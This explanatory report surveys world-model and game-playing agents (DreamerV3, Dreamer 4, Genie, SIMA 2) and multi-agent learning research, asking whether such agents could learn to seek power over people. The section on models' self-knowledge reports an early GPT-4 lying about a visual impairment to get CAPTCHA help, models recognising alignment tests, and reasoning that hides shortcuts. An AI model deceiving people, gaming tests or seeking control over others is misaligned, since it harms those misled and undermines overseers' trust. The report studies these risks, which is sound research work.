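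DreamerV3 has the same type of world model as PlaNet, the planning agent described earlier, but unlike PlaNet it doesn't search for a plan before each move. It uses the model to train its actor but doesn't use it afterwards to compare plans. If the orchard rival gained a second way in, DreamerV3 might have to practise in imagination again before it stopped using the lever. DreamerV3 therefore has a predictive model of its world but doesn't clearly do what Carlsmith calls agentic planning.

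One experiment gives more support to the idea that such agents could come to represent power. Hafner and colleagues blocked different learning signals from shaping the world model and found that performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct observations, and less on learning to predict reward. The 2021 XLand agent represented little that did not affect its current reward, but training an agent to predict everything it sees encourages it to represent what a rival is doing even before any reward depends on it.

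### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft puts the player in a randomly generated world of blocks to dig up, carry and build with. Diamonds lie deep underground, and getting one requires a series of tools. A wooden pickaxe can mine the stone for a stone pickaxe, which can mine the iron ore for an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamond. Experienced players take about 20 minutes to get a diamond.

Hafner and colleagues gave the agent one point for each of 12 items on this route, from the first log to the diamond, but only the first time it obtained the item in an episode. They also subtracted 0.01 points for each heart of health the agent lost and added 0.01 for each heart it regained. An episode ended when the agent died or after 36,000 steps (30 minutes).

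Ten Dreamer agents trained separately, and all ten found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 1,400 hours of play. Each trained on a single graphics processor for nine days, without human data. None of the comparison algorithms found a diamond, though several obtained advanced items such as the iron pickaxe.

Finding a diamond at least once in every training run is much easier than finding one in every episode. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), which tries to improve on DreamerV3, describes it as solving the diamond challenge only occasionally and suggests that poor long-term memory may be the cause.

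The researchers also made the game easier to learn. Normally a player breaks a block by holding down the mouse button, sometimes for hundreds of steps. An untrained agent choosing at random among 25 actions would have about a 10^-560 chance of picking the right one 400 times in a row, so the researchers made blocks break within a few steps. The agent could craft an item with a single action instead of working through a menu. Besides a small image, it received a count of everything it was carrying and a record of the most it had held of each item, which showed what it had already achieved.

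The 12 rewards partly served as a curriculum. Because later rewards were discounted, an agent rewarded only for the diamond would have had almost no reason to chop wood at the start. Hafner and colleagues are right that they used no adaptive curriculum, since the rewards never changed, but people who knew the route to the diamond chose which items to reward. To train an agent to gain power over people in the same way, someone would have to write down the stages of a takeover and reward each one.

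The agents learned to collect some things purely as a means to an end. An iron pickaxe takes three iron ingots, but only the first ingot earns a point, so the other two are worth collecting only for the pickaxe. This is a simple case of gathering resources for later use, though the critic could learn that ingots are valuable without the agent having any general idea of what resources are good for.

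### Dreamer 4 and learning from recordings

DreamerV3 had to play Minecraft to learn it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its successor, Dreamer 4, which learned without playing the game. It was trained on 2,541 hours of Minecraft that paid players had recorded for VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent. The recordings include the players' mouse and keyboard actions.

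First, the world model learns to predict what happens next in the recordings. Dreamer 4 then learns to imitate the players and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the policy practises inside the world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it learned by imitation.

An agent that trains on predictions can learn to exploit mistakes in them, as the seekers in hide-and-seek exploited a quirk of their simulator. A world model trained mostly on successful play would predict success too readily. Hafner and colleagues therefore selected half the training data because it showed successes, but trained the model's predictions only on the other half, a random sample of play. They also didn't give the current task as an input to the part of the network that predicts the future. Otherwise it might predict a diamond because the task was to find one, regardless of what the agent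 did.

The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in the real game for 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes each. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven episodes. They also trained an agent built on Gemma 3, a model pretrained on images and text, to imitate the same players, and it made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practice in imagination improved on imitation alone, and the gain was larger for harder items.

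| | DreamerV3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training experience | About 1,400 hours of its own play | 2,541 hours of recorded human play |
| Observations | Small image, inventory, health and other readings | Larger image only |
| Controls | 25 actions, with one-step crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Help along the route | Points for 12 items | A fixed series of prompts naming the next sub-task |
| Diamonds | At least one in each of ten training runs | In 0.7% of test episodes |

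The two results measure different things under different conditions, so they don't show which agent is better at finding diamonds. Because of the prompts, Dreamer 4 also didn't have to work out the order of the sub-tasks.

To check the world model itself, Hafner and colleagues had a person play inside it. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model they tested. However, Dreamer 4's world model can use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and inventory items sometimes become unclear or change. Suppose an orchard agent shut the gate in such a model and walked away for ten seconds. Unless the gate was still in view, the model would have no record of it, so the agent could hardly learn the value of lasting control.

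Dreamer 4 counts as a pretrained agent because it starts from recordings of human play, while DreamerV3 learns from scratch. But these recordings, like the game records used to train AlphaGo, contain little about people beyond how they play.

Hafner and colleagues trained the world model on all 2,541 hours of video but gave it the players' actions for only 100 of them. This achieved 85% of the improvement that came from training with all the actions on one measure of image accuracy, and all of it on another. When they gave the model actions only from Minecraft's ordinary landscape, it could still predict the effects of actions fairly well in two other regions, which look very different and appeared in its training data only as video without actions.

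Most video has no record of the actions behind it, so these results suggest that a world model could learn from ordinary footage with only a few examples of what the controls do. The researchers propose general internet video as a next step. An agent could then practise among predicted people before it met real ones. What the agent learned would still depend on what the footage covered. When the researchers left out all video of one of the other regions, the model's predictions there were poor.

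### How a Genie world produces the next frame

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds for people or other agents to explore. In *Genie 2* (2024), Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues describe a system that starts from a single image, which an encoder compresses into a grid of numbers. A Transformer uses the past grids and the player's key press to produce the next grid, which a decoder turns into a picture. The new grid is added to the past grids, and the cycle repeats.

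Genie 2 and Dreamer 4 both produce each new frame by diffusion. During training, the network sees frames mixed with random noise. In Dreamer 4 the mixture is

$$x_\tau = (1-\tau)\,x_0 + \tau\,x_1$$

where x₀ is noise, x₁ is the compressed frame, and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The network learns to recover the frame from the mixture. To generate a new frame, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. A standard version that took 64 passes per frame managed only 0.8 frames per second. Dreamer 4 takes four passes and, with a more efficient network, generates 21, slightly more than Minecraft's own 20.

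Errors tend to build up because the network bases each frame on frames it generated itself. Dreamer 4 adds a little noise to past frames so that small flaws in them matter less. In one clip from the Genie 2 post, a ghost appears in a garden although the player has done nothing.

According to *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the model has no explicit 3D representation of its worlds. It creates them frame by frame from a description and the user's actions, and has to refer back to earlier frames when the user returns to a place. A hand-written simulator would store whether an orchard gate was shut. In Genie 3, a shut gate that had gone out of view would therefore stay shut only while the network could still use the frames that showed it.

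### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

| Version | How a world starts | How long it lasts | Events and characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie 2, December 2024 | An image | Consistent for up to a minute; most examples run 10 to 20 seconds | Animated characters that respond to the player |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | A text description | Largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory of up to a minute | Text prompts change the weather or add objects and characters |
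| Genie 4, October 2026 | Text or an image | A few minutes of interaction | Live prompts direct longer events, and characters speak |

Genie 3 was the first of these models to run in real time at full quality, at 24 frames per second. Parker-Holder and Fruchter say that prompted events could help agents learn to handle the unexpected. They also say that the agent itself can take only a narrow range of actions, which do not necessarily include the prompted events, and that accurately simulating several independent agents in one world was still an open research problem.

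Genie 3 also has no information about an agent's goal. It only generates what follows from the agent's actions, so training an agent in its worlds requires a separate way to assign rewards. DeepMind has since had SIMA 2, an agent built on a language model, practise in Genie 3 worlds.

The Indian Express reports that DeepMind announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026. Google DeepMind says on its *Genie 4* page that generated people move and behave naturally and can talk to the user and to each other. The company's Gemini models provide some of the reasoning that keeps a scene coherent. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) explains that one of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, monitors the scene, breaks a requested event into steps and checks whether each step has happened. In a robotics experiment, the larger Gemini 4 Argon planned a task and passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions.

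Press reports say that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for two minutes, twice its predecessor's limit. A Russian-language report, kv.by's *Google представила ИИ-модель Genie 4*, suggests that this comparison comes from the 60-second cap Google put on sessions when it opened Genie 3 to subscribers in January 2026. DeepMind's own descriptions give "a few minutes" of interaction for both versions, so they show no clear gain in duration.

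Google DeepMind warns that details and objects in Genie 4 can still change or drift, especially in longer runs, after several complex prompts or as the user moves around. It still lists complex interactions between users, several independent agents and a shared environment as unsolved. ENTER.CO's *Genie 4* points out that the company chose the published demonstrations itself. They show that a generated person can act convincingly, but not how often generated people behave as real people would.

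### What these worlds can teach about power

Single-player Minecraft has about 30 kinds of creature to deal with or fight, but no society, so even a perfect model of this world would contain nothing about power over humans. DreamerV3 can learn there that better tools give it access to better materials, but not what makes people follow an order, because nobody in the game gives or follows one.

Video of human life mostly shows what obedience looks like, not the reasons for it. Suppose a guard at a car park raises the barrier for a manager who shows a pass. A network trained on many similar clips could predict that the barrier would go up, but the clips would not show the guard's contract, the monthly wages or the colleague who was dismissed for refusing. If the company had sacked the manager that morning, the scene might look exactly the same until the guard checked a list. A model has to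 get cases like this right to predict the effects of gaining or losing power, and ordinary footage gives it few chances to learn them.

Some video does explain why people obey, for example in recordings of trials, strikes and political speeches. Talking characters could also help. An agent in a Genie 4 world might ask the guard who gives the orders and get a sensible answer, since the underlying Gemini models have learned from human text. A learner that started from scratch would then get human knowledge through its environment. But the guard might claim to obey only the manager and then raise the barrier for anyone who walked up. An agent rewarded for getting through would learn how the guard behaves and gain nothing from the explanation.

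Prompted events have a similar weakness. A developer could type that the guards now answer to a new chief, and the world might show them saluting someone else. The agent would see power shift without causing the change, so it would learn little about how to bring one about. Sessions of a few minutes add to the problem, as short episodes did in the orchard, because power over an institution usually takes months or years to bring benefits.

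heise online's *Like 2021 with LLMs* reports that Jack Parker-Holder, who led the work on Genie 2, regards social intelligence, the understanding of how people behave in unpredictable situations, as a challenge for a later stage of this research. He also thinks it is where world models have the most potential.

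## Agents that start with human knowledge: SIMA and SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is an agent that plays ordinary video games. It is built on a language model, so it brings what the model learned from text into every world it enters. Text about wages, contracts and dismissals, for example, can explain why a guard obeys his manager, which a video of the guard raising a barrier doesn't.

Its predecessor, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), started with much less. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced it as an agent that follows instructions across many games rather than pursuing high scores. It saw only what a human player would see on the screen and used a keyboard and mouse. According to *One Agent, Many Environments*, judges assessed it on nearly 1,500 instructions. In the space game No Man's Sky, it succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 60% for the people whose play it had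 learned from. It did much better than versions trained on a single game.

SIMA had a pretrained vision system but learned language only from the descriptions attached to its gameplay recordings, so its vocabulary was limited to the words in them. It couldn't write or reason in text. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports that some basic skills transferred to new games but that SIMA still couldn't do many tasks, and it lists stronger pretrained models among the next steps.

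### How SIMA 2 works

*SIMA 2* (2025), from Google DeepMind's SIMA Team, describes an agent that starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model that can also process images. The agent regularly receives a new picture of the screen, which is added to a short history of earlier pictures, instructions and its own text. It then writes text that can include private reasoning, a message to the user, and a list of key presses and mouse movements. A program converts that list into input for the game. The agent has no access to the game's internal data.

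The first stage of training is imitation, and most of the data comes from recordings of people playing. Some players described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one person giving live instructions and the other carrying them out.

These recordings don't contain the players' reasoning, so the team had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit a fairly small number of good recordings. They also mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that SIMA 2 would keep its other abilities.

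The second stage is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Each task consists of a saved game state, an instruction and a test for success. Contractors explored the games and suggested most of the tasks, and the team removed any that a person couldn't finish within a time limit. Training covered seven commercial games and three research environments.

### Success rates in familiar and unfamiliar games

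In the training games, SIMA 2 completed 65% of its test tasks, compared with 31% for SIMA and 71% for human players, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act* (2025). Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) explains that SIMA's score comes from a new and much harder set of tests. The human scores depend on the time allowed, since some tasks lasted only three seconds and people often ran out of time because of system delays or because they weren't ready. SIMA 2 still had clear room for improvement in combat and gathering resources.

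Without the extra training, Gemini could do very little in these games, despite its broad knowledge of subjects like Minecraft and Vikings. On the automatically checked tasks, Flash-Lite succeeded 3.2% of the time and the larger Pro model 7.0%, even though the team had worked hard on the prompts.

The team also tested SIMA 2 on two held-out games. ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, came out in 2024, so Gemini probably had little information about it. MineDojo is a set of tasks in Minecraft, which people have written about extensively. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than ten percentage points in both. SIMA completed tasks in only two of the 50 Minecraft categories, collecting dirt and fighting spiders, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26.

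People who had never played these games succeeded on about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks on their first attempt. The SIMA Team considers the agent's initial performance close to theirs, but warns against reading much into the comparison. People tended to fail because they ran out of time, while the agent tended to fail because it explored badly. People also learned the games within two or three tasks, so the team counted only their first attempts.

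A less formal test used The Gunk, an adventure game with a suction tool that none of the training games had. SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes with a person giving it instructions. It read the words "absorb" and "hold" on the screen and worked out that it had to hold down the mouse button. A from-scratch learner couldn't have read the words, so it would have had to find the right button by trial and error.

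Julian Togelius, a researcher in AI and games, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode", according to a summary of his remarks in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He also said that earlier attempts to train systems on multiple games hadn't succeeded.

### What the base model lost

Training a language model on keyboard and mouse movements can weaken abilities it already had. The SIMA Team measured this with three standard tests and expressed each change as a percentage of the original Gemini model's score.

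| Test | After imitation | After reinforcement learning as well |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Competition maths | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Advanced science questions | −16.3% | −19.5% |

The team calls these losses modest. That seems fair for code, but less so for science, where the final agent lost about a fifth of the original score. None of the tests covers history, politics or how people behave, so we can't tell from them how much of Gemini's knowledge about people survived. The agent can still hold a conversation and draw on general knowledge, which suggests that much of it survived.

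### The self-improvement loop

After this training, SIMA 2 can practise in a new game without further human demonstrations. A separate Gemini model sets its tasks, and another scores its attempts.

1. The task setter looks at the current state of the game and gives an instruction that the agent can probably carry out.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. The scorer watches a video of the attempt and gives it a mark from 0 to 100, which depends partly on whether the agent finished the task and partly on whether it wasted actions. A mark of 50 or more counts as success.
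4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the improved agent starts the next round.

The task setter can also choose tasks that exercise weak skills. Earlier systems used a learnability score for this, based on a measured success rate, whereas the task setter relies on a language model's judgement. To make the scorer reliable, the team adjusted the scorer's prompt until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts in a small sample.

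In ASKA, the team first ran the loop on a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 passed fewer than a quarter of them at the start and all of them by the end. Its average mark rose above that of people who had played ASKA for at least several hours. However, the scorer that awarded these marks also guided the training, so some of the gain could come from learning what that scorer rewards.

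The next experiment was less open to this objection. This time the task setter chose the tasks and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. Afterwards a person told the agent what to do in a new game, and the team recorded how far it got. It advanced much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. The game itself registers whether a player has built a shelter, so a lenient scorer can't explain this result.

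Players who run a village in ASKA eventually recruit villagers and give them jobs, which is a simple form of authority over others. The team's prompt directed the task setter towards gathering, crafting, menus and building. A different prompt could have directed it towards or away from managing villagers.

The team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3. They trained the agent in urban scenes, with tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and tested it in natural scenes, with tasks such as walking to a red mushroom. Scores rose on nearly all of the training tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks. The agent mainly transferred its ability to find things and walk to them, and the controls and the scorer stayed the same.

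The SIMA Team suggests that an agent in such a loop could invent and learn new tasks endlessly. They didn't measure whether the later tasks required new skills, so it is unknown whether the loop would level off as POET did.

### What pretraining adds

When a user told SIMA 2 to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it reasoned that this meant the red one. It also followed instructions in French, German and Mandarin Chinese, although all its gameplay training was in English, and it took an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji to mean that it should chop down a tree. Once the agent had learned to act in a game, it could use knowledge like this, which it had not learned from the games.

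A pretrained agent might become able to use its knowledge of people in the same way. The text that language models train on describes how governments fall, what money buys, how people persuade one another and which companies develop AI. Suppose a human guarded the orchard gate. A from-scratch learner would have to drop berries near him by chance, probably many times, before it could learn anything about bribery. A pretrained agent could think of a bribe before acting, though it might be wrong about this particular guard.

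SIMA 2's success in connecting a tomato with a red house is only weak evidence that it could work out what would follow from control of the gate. That would take many steps of reasoning rather than one, including predicting how the guard would respond and whether his employer would replace him.

### What models know about themselves

Situational awareness raises the same question about knowledge and its use, and researchers have studied it more. Ngo and colleagues wrote that language models knew many facts but didn't reliably apply them. They expect training to make models better at applying what they know, because a model that understands its own abilities can better judge which actions will work.

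In one of Ngo and colleagues' examples, an early version of GPT-4 needed a person's help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The model reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and told the person that it had a visual impairment. Its plan drew on knowledge about itself and about how a human would react. Ngo and colleagues note that some of their examples used prompts that encouraged the model to think about itself, and they are mainly concerned with models that do so without prompting.

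Most measurements test what a model knows more directly than how it uses that knowledge. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests whether models know facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, and can identify the setting in which they are running. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) points out that the dataset has no tasks in which a model must simulate its own execution. A model could answer some of the factual questions by repeating statements about similar models from its training data.

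Other findings are harder to attribute to memory. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models could describe habits they had picked up in training, such as taking big risks, without being trained to describe them. It also cites a study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues which found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise alignment tests from transcripts and often identify their exact purpose.

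*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review of 19 studies, is more sceptical. It rates situational awareness "weakly implausible" on the evidence available for models up to mid-2025. The study with the soundest method found evidence against it, and two studies with positive results couldn't distinguish self-knowledge from memorisation. Scoring the studies strictly changes the rating to "highly implausible", while scoring them generously could change it to "weakly plausible". These ratings describe the strength and direction of the evidence and aren't estimates of probability, and newer models may well differ.

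The review recommends testing deception through behaviour instead of relying on models' self-reports. The same advice makes sense for testing what a model knows about power.

### Knowing about power and planning with it

SIMA 2's tests cover eight kinds of skill, including navigation, construction, menu use and combat. The tasks closest to involving other people are talking to a computer-controlled character and buying a chair. An agent could pass every test without knowing what control over people would bring, so the tests do not measure knowledge of power.

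The training also gives the agent little reason to use such knowledge. It earns reward for doing what it was told, usually within a short time limit, and the imitation data includes examples of standing still after finishing a task. In the orchard, an agent told to pick one berry and then stop would have no use for the gate, however much it knew about gates. SIMA 2 also has a short memory and struggles with long tasks that require many steps of reasoning.

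The team partly got around these limits by adding Gemini Pro as a planner. It periodically reviews recent video, sends SIMA 2 an instruction and writes a summary for its own later use. In one test, the combined system retained a user's opening request to do the opposite of every later instruction, and it stayed on the ground when told to jump. If such a system ever planned around power, most of the relevant understanding could come from Gemini Pro, which had no SIMA training. The system's success in a game would then be weak evidence of what it had learned in the simulated worlds.

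Reading the agent's reasoning would only partly help to settle where a plan came from. SIMA 2 learned to write reasoning partly from examples that Gemini Pro wrote after a person had already acted. Ngo and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models relied on an obvious shortcut, such as the correct answer always being "A", and then gave plausible explanations that didn't mention it.

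A better test would change the situation and see whether the agent's plan changes with it. Researchers could tell a pretrained agent in the orchard to collect as many berries as possible, without mentioning the gate or the rival. In some episodes shutting the gate would keep the rival out, and in others the rival would have a second way in. An agent that shut the gate only when it helped, from its first attempt, would be using what it knows about control. That knowledge would still cover only a gate and a simple rival, a small part of what Carlsmith's definition requires.

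Google DeepMind's next project would give agents much more to plan about. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes a partnership with the studio behind EVE Online, a space game in which thousands of players have built alliances, fought wars and run an economy for more than 20 years. Google DeepMind wants agents that can negotiate and plan over weeks, months or even years. The research will begin in an offline copy of the game, so the agents will not at first deal with the players who made its world political.

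## Learning from and about other agents

To negotiate in EVE Online, or just to race a rival to a lever, an agent has to predict another learner. In a world without co-players, an action in a given situation has the same chance of working however long training lasts. With a co-player, that chance also depends on what the other does:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi_{other}(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b)$$

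Here s is the current state, a is the agent's action, b is the co-player's action and s′ is the next state. T stands for the rules of the world, which stay fixed, and π_other is the co-player's policy, which can change. Suppose an orchard agent heads for the lever and its rival blocks the path one time in ten, so the agent gets through nine times in ten. Once the rival has learned to block the path nine times in ten, the same move from the same square works only one time in ten, although the grid has not changed. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* that a policy that works against one set of co-players can become useless when the co-players change.

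Co-players also have skills, goals and beliefs that the agent can't observe, so two rivals that look identical may call for opposite responses.

### Three ways to cope, and how to tell them apart

The simplest way to cope with a rival is a fixed reaction, such as running for the lever whenever one comes into view. An agent can also keep statistics on how its rivals behave. It might notice that one rival blocks the path far more often than the others, and take a detour whenever it meets that rival. The most demanding approach is theory of mind, which means modelling what the rival wants and believes. An agent can win with any of the three, so its score alone isn't enough to tell which one it uses.

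Tests with unfamiliar co-players expose fixed reactions, because a routine that suited the old partners often fails with new ones. These tests don't show whether an agent has a theory of mind or only tracks statistics of other players' behavior, since either kind of agent can adjust after watching a newcomer for a while.

False-belief tasks are meant to distinguish tracking another agent's beliefs from predicting its actions from past behaviour. *EnactToM* (2026) calls them the gold standard for checking whether an agent can represent a belief that differs from reality. Suppose orchard rivals usually walk to the gate when it is open and to the lever when the gate is shut, and the agent shuts the gate while its rival is out of sight. An agent relying on past behaviour would expect the rival to go to the lever. An agent that tracks beliefs would expect it to go to the gate, which the rival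 still thinks is open. The situation has to be new, because an agent that had met it many times could predict correctly from statistics alone. This is hard to arrange for language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the classic false-belief stories and their answers are widely available online and probably in most training data.

Researchers can also study an agent's network with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact, such as a partner's speed, from the network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds, the network carries that information, though the agent's policy may not use it.

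### Melting Pot

Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar co-players. It has 21 substrates, Leibo and colleagues' term for the physical part of a game, including the map, objects and rules. To make a test scenario, the researchers combine a substrate with a background population of separately trained agents. The agents under test can train on the substrate for any length of time, but they never meet the background agents before the test. There are more than 80 scenarios, with two to sixteen players. The tested agents are in the majority in some scenarios and in the minority in others.

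One substrate, Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, is a social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off. Eight players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When one player hits another with a beam, the tokens they hold decide what each of them earns:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
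| Defect | 4 | 1 |

Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, but two defectors get 1 each, while two cooperators get 3 each. Players with both kinds of token play a mixture, so someone with three cooperate tokens and one defect token counts as three-quarters cooperative. Against a pure defector, this player earns 0.75 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25, while the defector earns 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25. Whoever earns less then loses all their tokens and drops out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so a defector can also remove a competitor for that time. Players can't see what others are holding, but they can watch what others pick up and respond to it.

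Leibo and colleagues trained agents on each substrate for a billion steps with three learning algorithms, along with "prosocial" versions that shared rewards equally during training. Many agents that did well with their training partners did badly with strangers. In a game where hunting a stag earns a reward only if the partner hunts it too, two kinds of prosocial agent matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

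Selfish agents did better overall, but not in Clean Up, a game in which apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to clean a polluted river. Only prosocial agents learned to do clearly better than random in that game. Later algorithms may well have improved on these scores, but the gap between training and test is still a good reason to distrust success an agent has shown only among familiar co-players.

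### Learning from an expert

Co-players can be unpredictable, but an agent can also learn from them. An orchard agent that watched a skilled rival use the lever might learn to use it without thousands of accidental pulls. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied when agents learn from experts in this way.

In their main game, an agent on a 13 by 13 grid has to repeatedly visit three identical tiles in an order it doesn't know. It earns 1 point for whichever tile it visits first and for each later tile in the right order, but loses 1.5 points for a wrong tile. Experts that already play well share the grid. They have no reason to teach, but every agent changes colour from red to blue as it earns points, so a novice can see who is doing well.

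Agents trained with PPO, the algorithm from hide-and-seek, learned nothing from the experts. They visited one tile, took the point and stopped. The reason lies in how such algorithms update a policy:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, R_t$$

The left side is the direction in which to change the network's weights θ, and R_t is the reward the agent earns after step t. If an episode brings no reward, every term in the sum is zero, so the novice's policy would not change even if an expert unlocked a door in front of the novice.

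Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the novices to predict their next observation. An expert's unexpected move produces a prediction error even when the novice gets no reward, so the network has to learn something about what experts do. Most training runs then produced novices that outscored the experts. These novices waited while an expert tried the tiles and incurred the penalties, then followed it once it had found the right order. Agents with the same prediction objective but no experts to watch never got past the first tile.

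Social learning also depended on how risky it was to explore alone. When the researchers removed the penalty for wrong tiles, agents didn't come to rely on the experts. With the penalty, novices could become too dependent on them. In one run, after about 500,000 episodes, the agent followed experts well but had largely stopped exploring when it was alone. The researchers then switched it to 75% solo episodes and 25% with experts. After that, it could both follow experts and explore alone, and it did better alone than agents that had always trained alone.

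The novices could also follow new experts in unfamiliar places, including a maze, because they had learned a more general skill than taking one route. But following a successful agent doesn't require any idea of its goal.

### What an agent remembers after the expert leaves

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) moved the task into a 3D world with hills and obstacles, where agents earn points by visiting coloured spheres in a hidden order. They wanted agents that would remember a demonstration and keep using it afterwards. Each task has two correct orders, one the reverse of the other, so an agent that guesses has a one in three chance of being right with four spheres and a one in twelve chance with five.

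They measured cultural transmission as

$$CT = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{full} - A_{solo}}{E} + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{A_{half} - A_{solo}}{E}$$

where E is the expert's score and the A terms are the agent's scores with the expert present throughout, absent throughout, or present for the first half only. An agent that ignores the expert gets about 0. One that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores E, 0 and half of E in the three conditions, which gives 0.75. One that also remembers gets about 1.

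The training method had five special ingredients, and the researchers removed them in turn.

| Ingredient removed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The expert | The agent avoided the spheres and scored nothing |
| Memory | The agent scored nothing |
| An extra objective, to predict where the co-player is | The agent treated the expert as background noise and scored nothing |
| Expert dropout (the expert disappears at random times) | The agent followed the expert but didn't remember the route |
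| A range of tasks that widens as the agent improves | Scores and transmission were much lower in complex worlds |

To test recall, Bhoopchand and colleagues ran ten consecutive 900-step trials without resetting the world, with the expert present only in the first. The full agent kept visiting the spheres in the right order for several trials, although its training episodes were only as long as two trials. An agent trained without expert dropout failed as soon as the expert left. The full agent could also remember a route recorded by a human player, though one member of the research team supplied all the recordings.

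The researchers borrowed another test from studies of animals. Both directions around the spheres earn the same reward, so an agent that works out the order by itself gains nothing by choosing the expert's direction. In 1,000 trials, all of the agent's complete circuits went in the direction the expert had shown. When the expert demonstrated a wrong order, the agent copied it and kept following it after the expert had left. The agent had trained only with near-perfect experts, so it had never needed to judge the quality of a demonstration.

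Bhoopchand and colleagues probed the agent's memory and found one unit that tracked whether the expert was present, which is much less than representing what the expert wants. They note that people imitate one another's beliefs, desires and intentions as well as movements, and they leave open whether this kind of training could produce theory of mind.

An earlier version of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), includes a short proof that social learning is impossible if an agent observes everything relevant, learns about each state separately, and earns rewards that the expert's actions don't affect. The agent's observations already contain everything that determines its reward, so the expert's behaviour adds nothing. An agent has more reason to study others when they know something it can't observe.

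### Dominance without a concept of rank

Learners that interact repeatedly can also develop lasting relationships. In XLand's version of Chicken, agents dominated weaker co-players. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used the same kind of game to study dominance among equals. Two players each either attack or yield, and each receives:

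| | Opponent yields | Opponent attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0 | −2 |
| Attack | 5 | −10 |

If the opponent attacks with probability q, attacking earns 5 − 15q on average and yielding earns −2q. Attacking is therefore better only if q is below 5/13, or about 38%. Suppose one agent by chance attacks a little more often than its partner. The partner learns to yield, which makes attacking even better for the first agent, and the difference between them grows.

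Rachum and colleagues trained 300 separate populations of six agents. In each episode, the agents paired off at random and played one round, and each agent observed only its opponent's number. A stable ranking formed in nearly every population, usually with one agent at the top that attacked everyone and one at the bottom that yielded to everyone. The rankings were arbitrary, since the 300 populations produced 248 different ones. When the researchers added noise to the numbers, so that agents often mistook one opponent for another, the gap between dominant and subordinate agents shrank.

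These hierarchies were self-enforcing because a superior usually fought back when a subordinate attacked, and both lost 10 points. The rankings could also persist after most members were replaced. When the researchers put two experienced agents in a group with four untrained ones, the newcomers largely recreated the old ranking among themselves. The median match was 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. A newcomer that always had to yield to the experienced agents may have become more submissive towards everyone.

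The reward did not refer to rank, so the hierarchy came only from the payoffs and ordinary learning. But each agent needed only a fixed reaction to each of five numbers. A lasting hierarchy with penalties for disobedience can therefore arise among agents that have no model of what rank is or what it brings them, so such a hierarchy is poor evidence of strategic awareness.

### Sanctions, reciprocity and alliances

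Other social behaviours often depend more heavily on what designers put into the game. Melting Pot has several examples:

| Behaviour | How it works | What the designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | In a berry-planting game, one hit from a beam freezes and marks a player, and a second hit soon afterwards removes it for a while | The beam, the mark and a 10-point penalty for the second hit |
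| Reciprocity | In Clean Up, some background agents clean the river only if others are cleaning | Special training rewards and a hand-written rule for when to clean |
| Alliances | In an apple-harvesting game, players can guard a room full of apples | A layout in which guarding a room takes two players |

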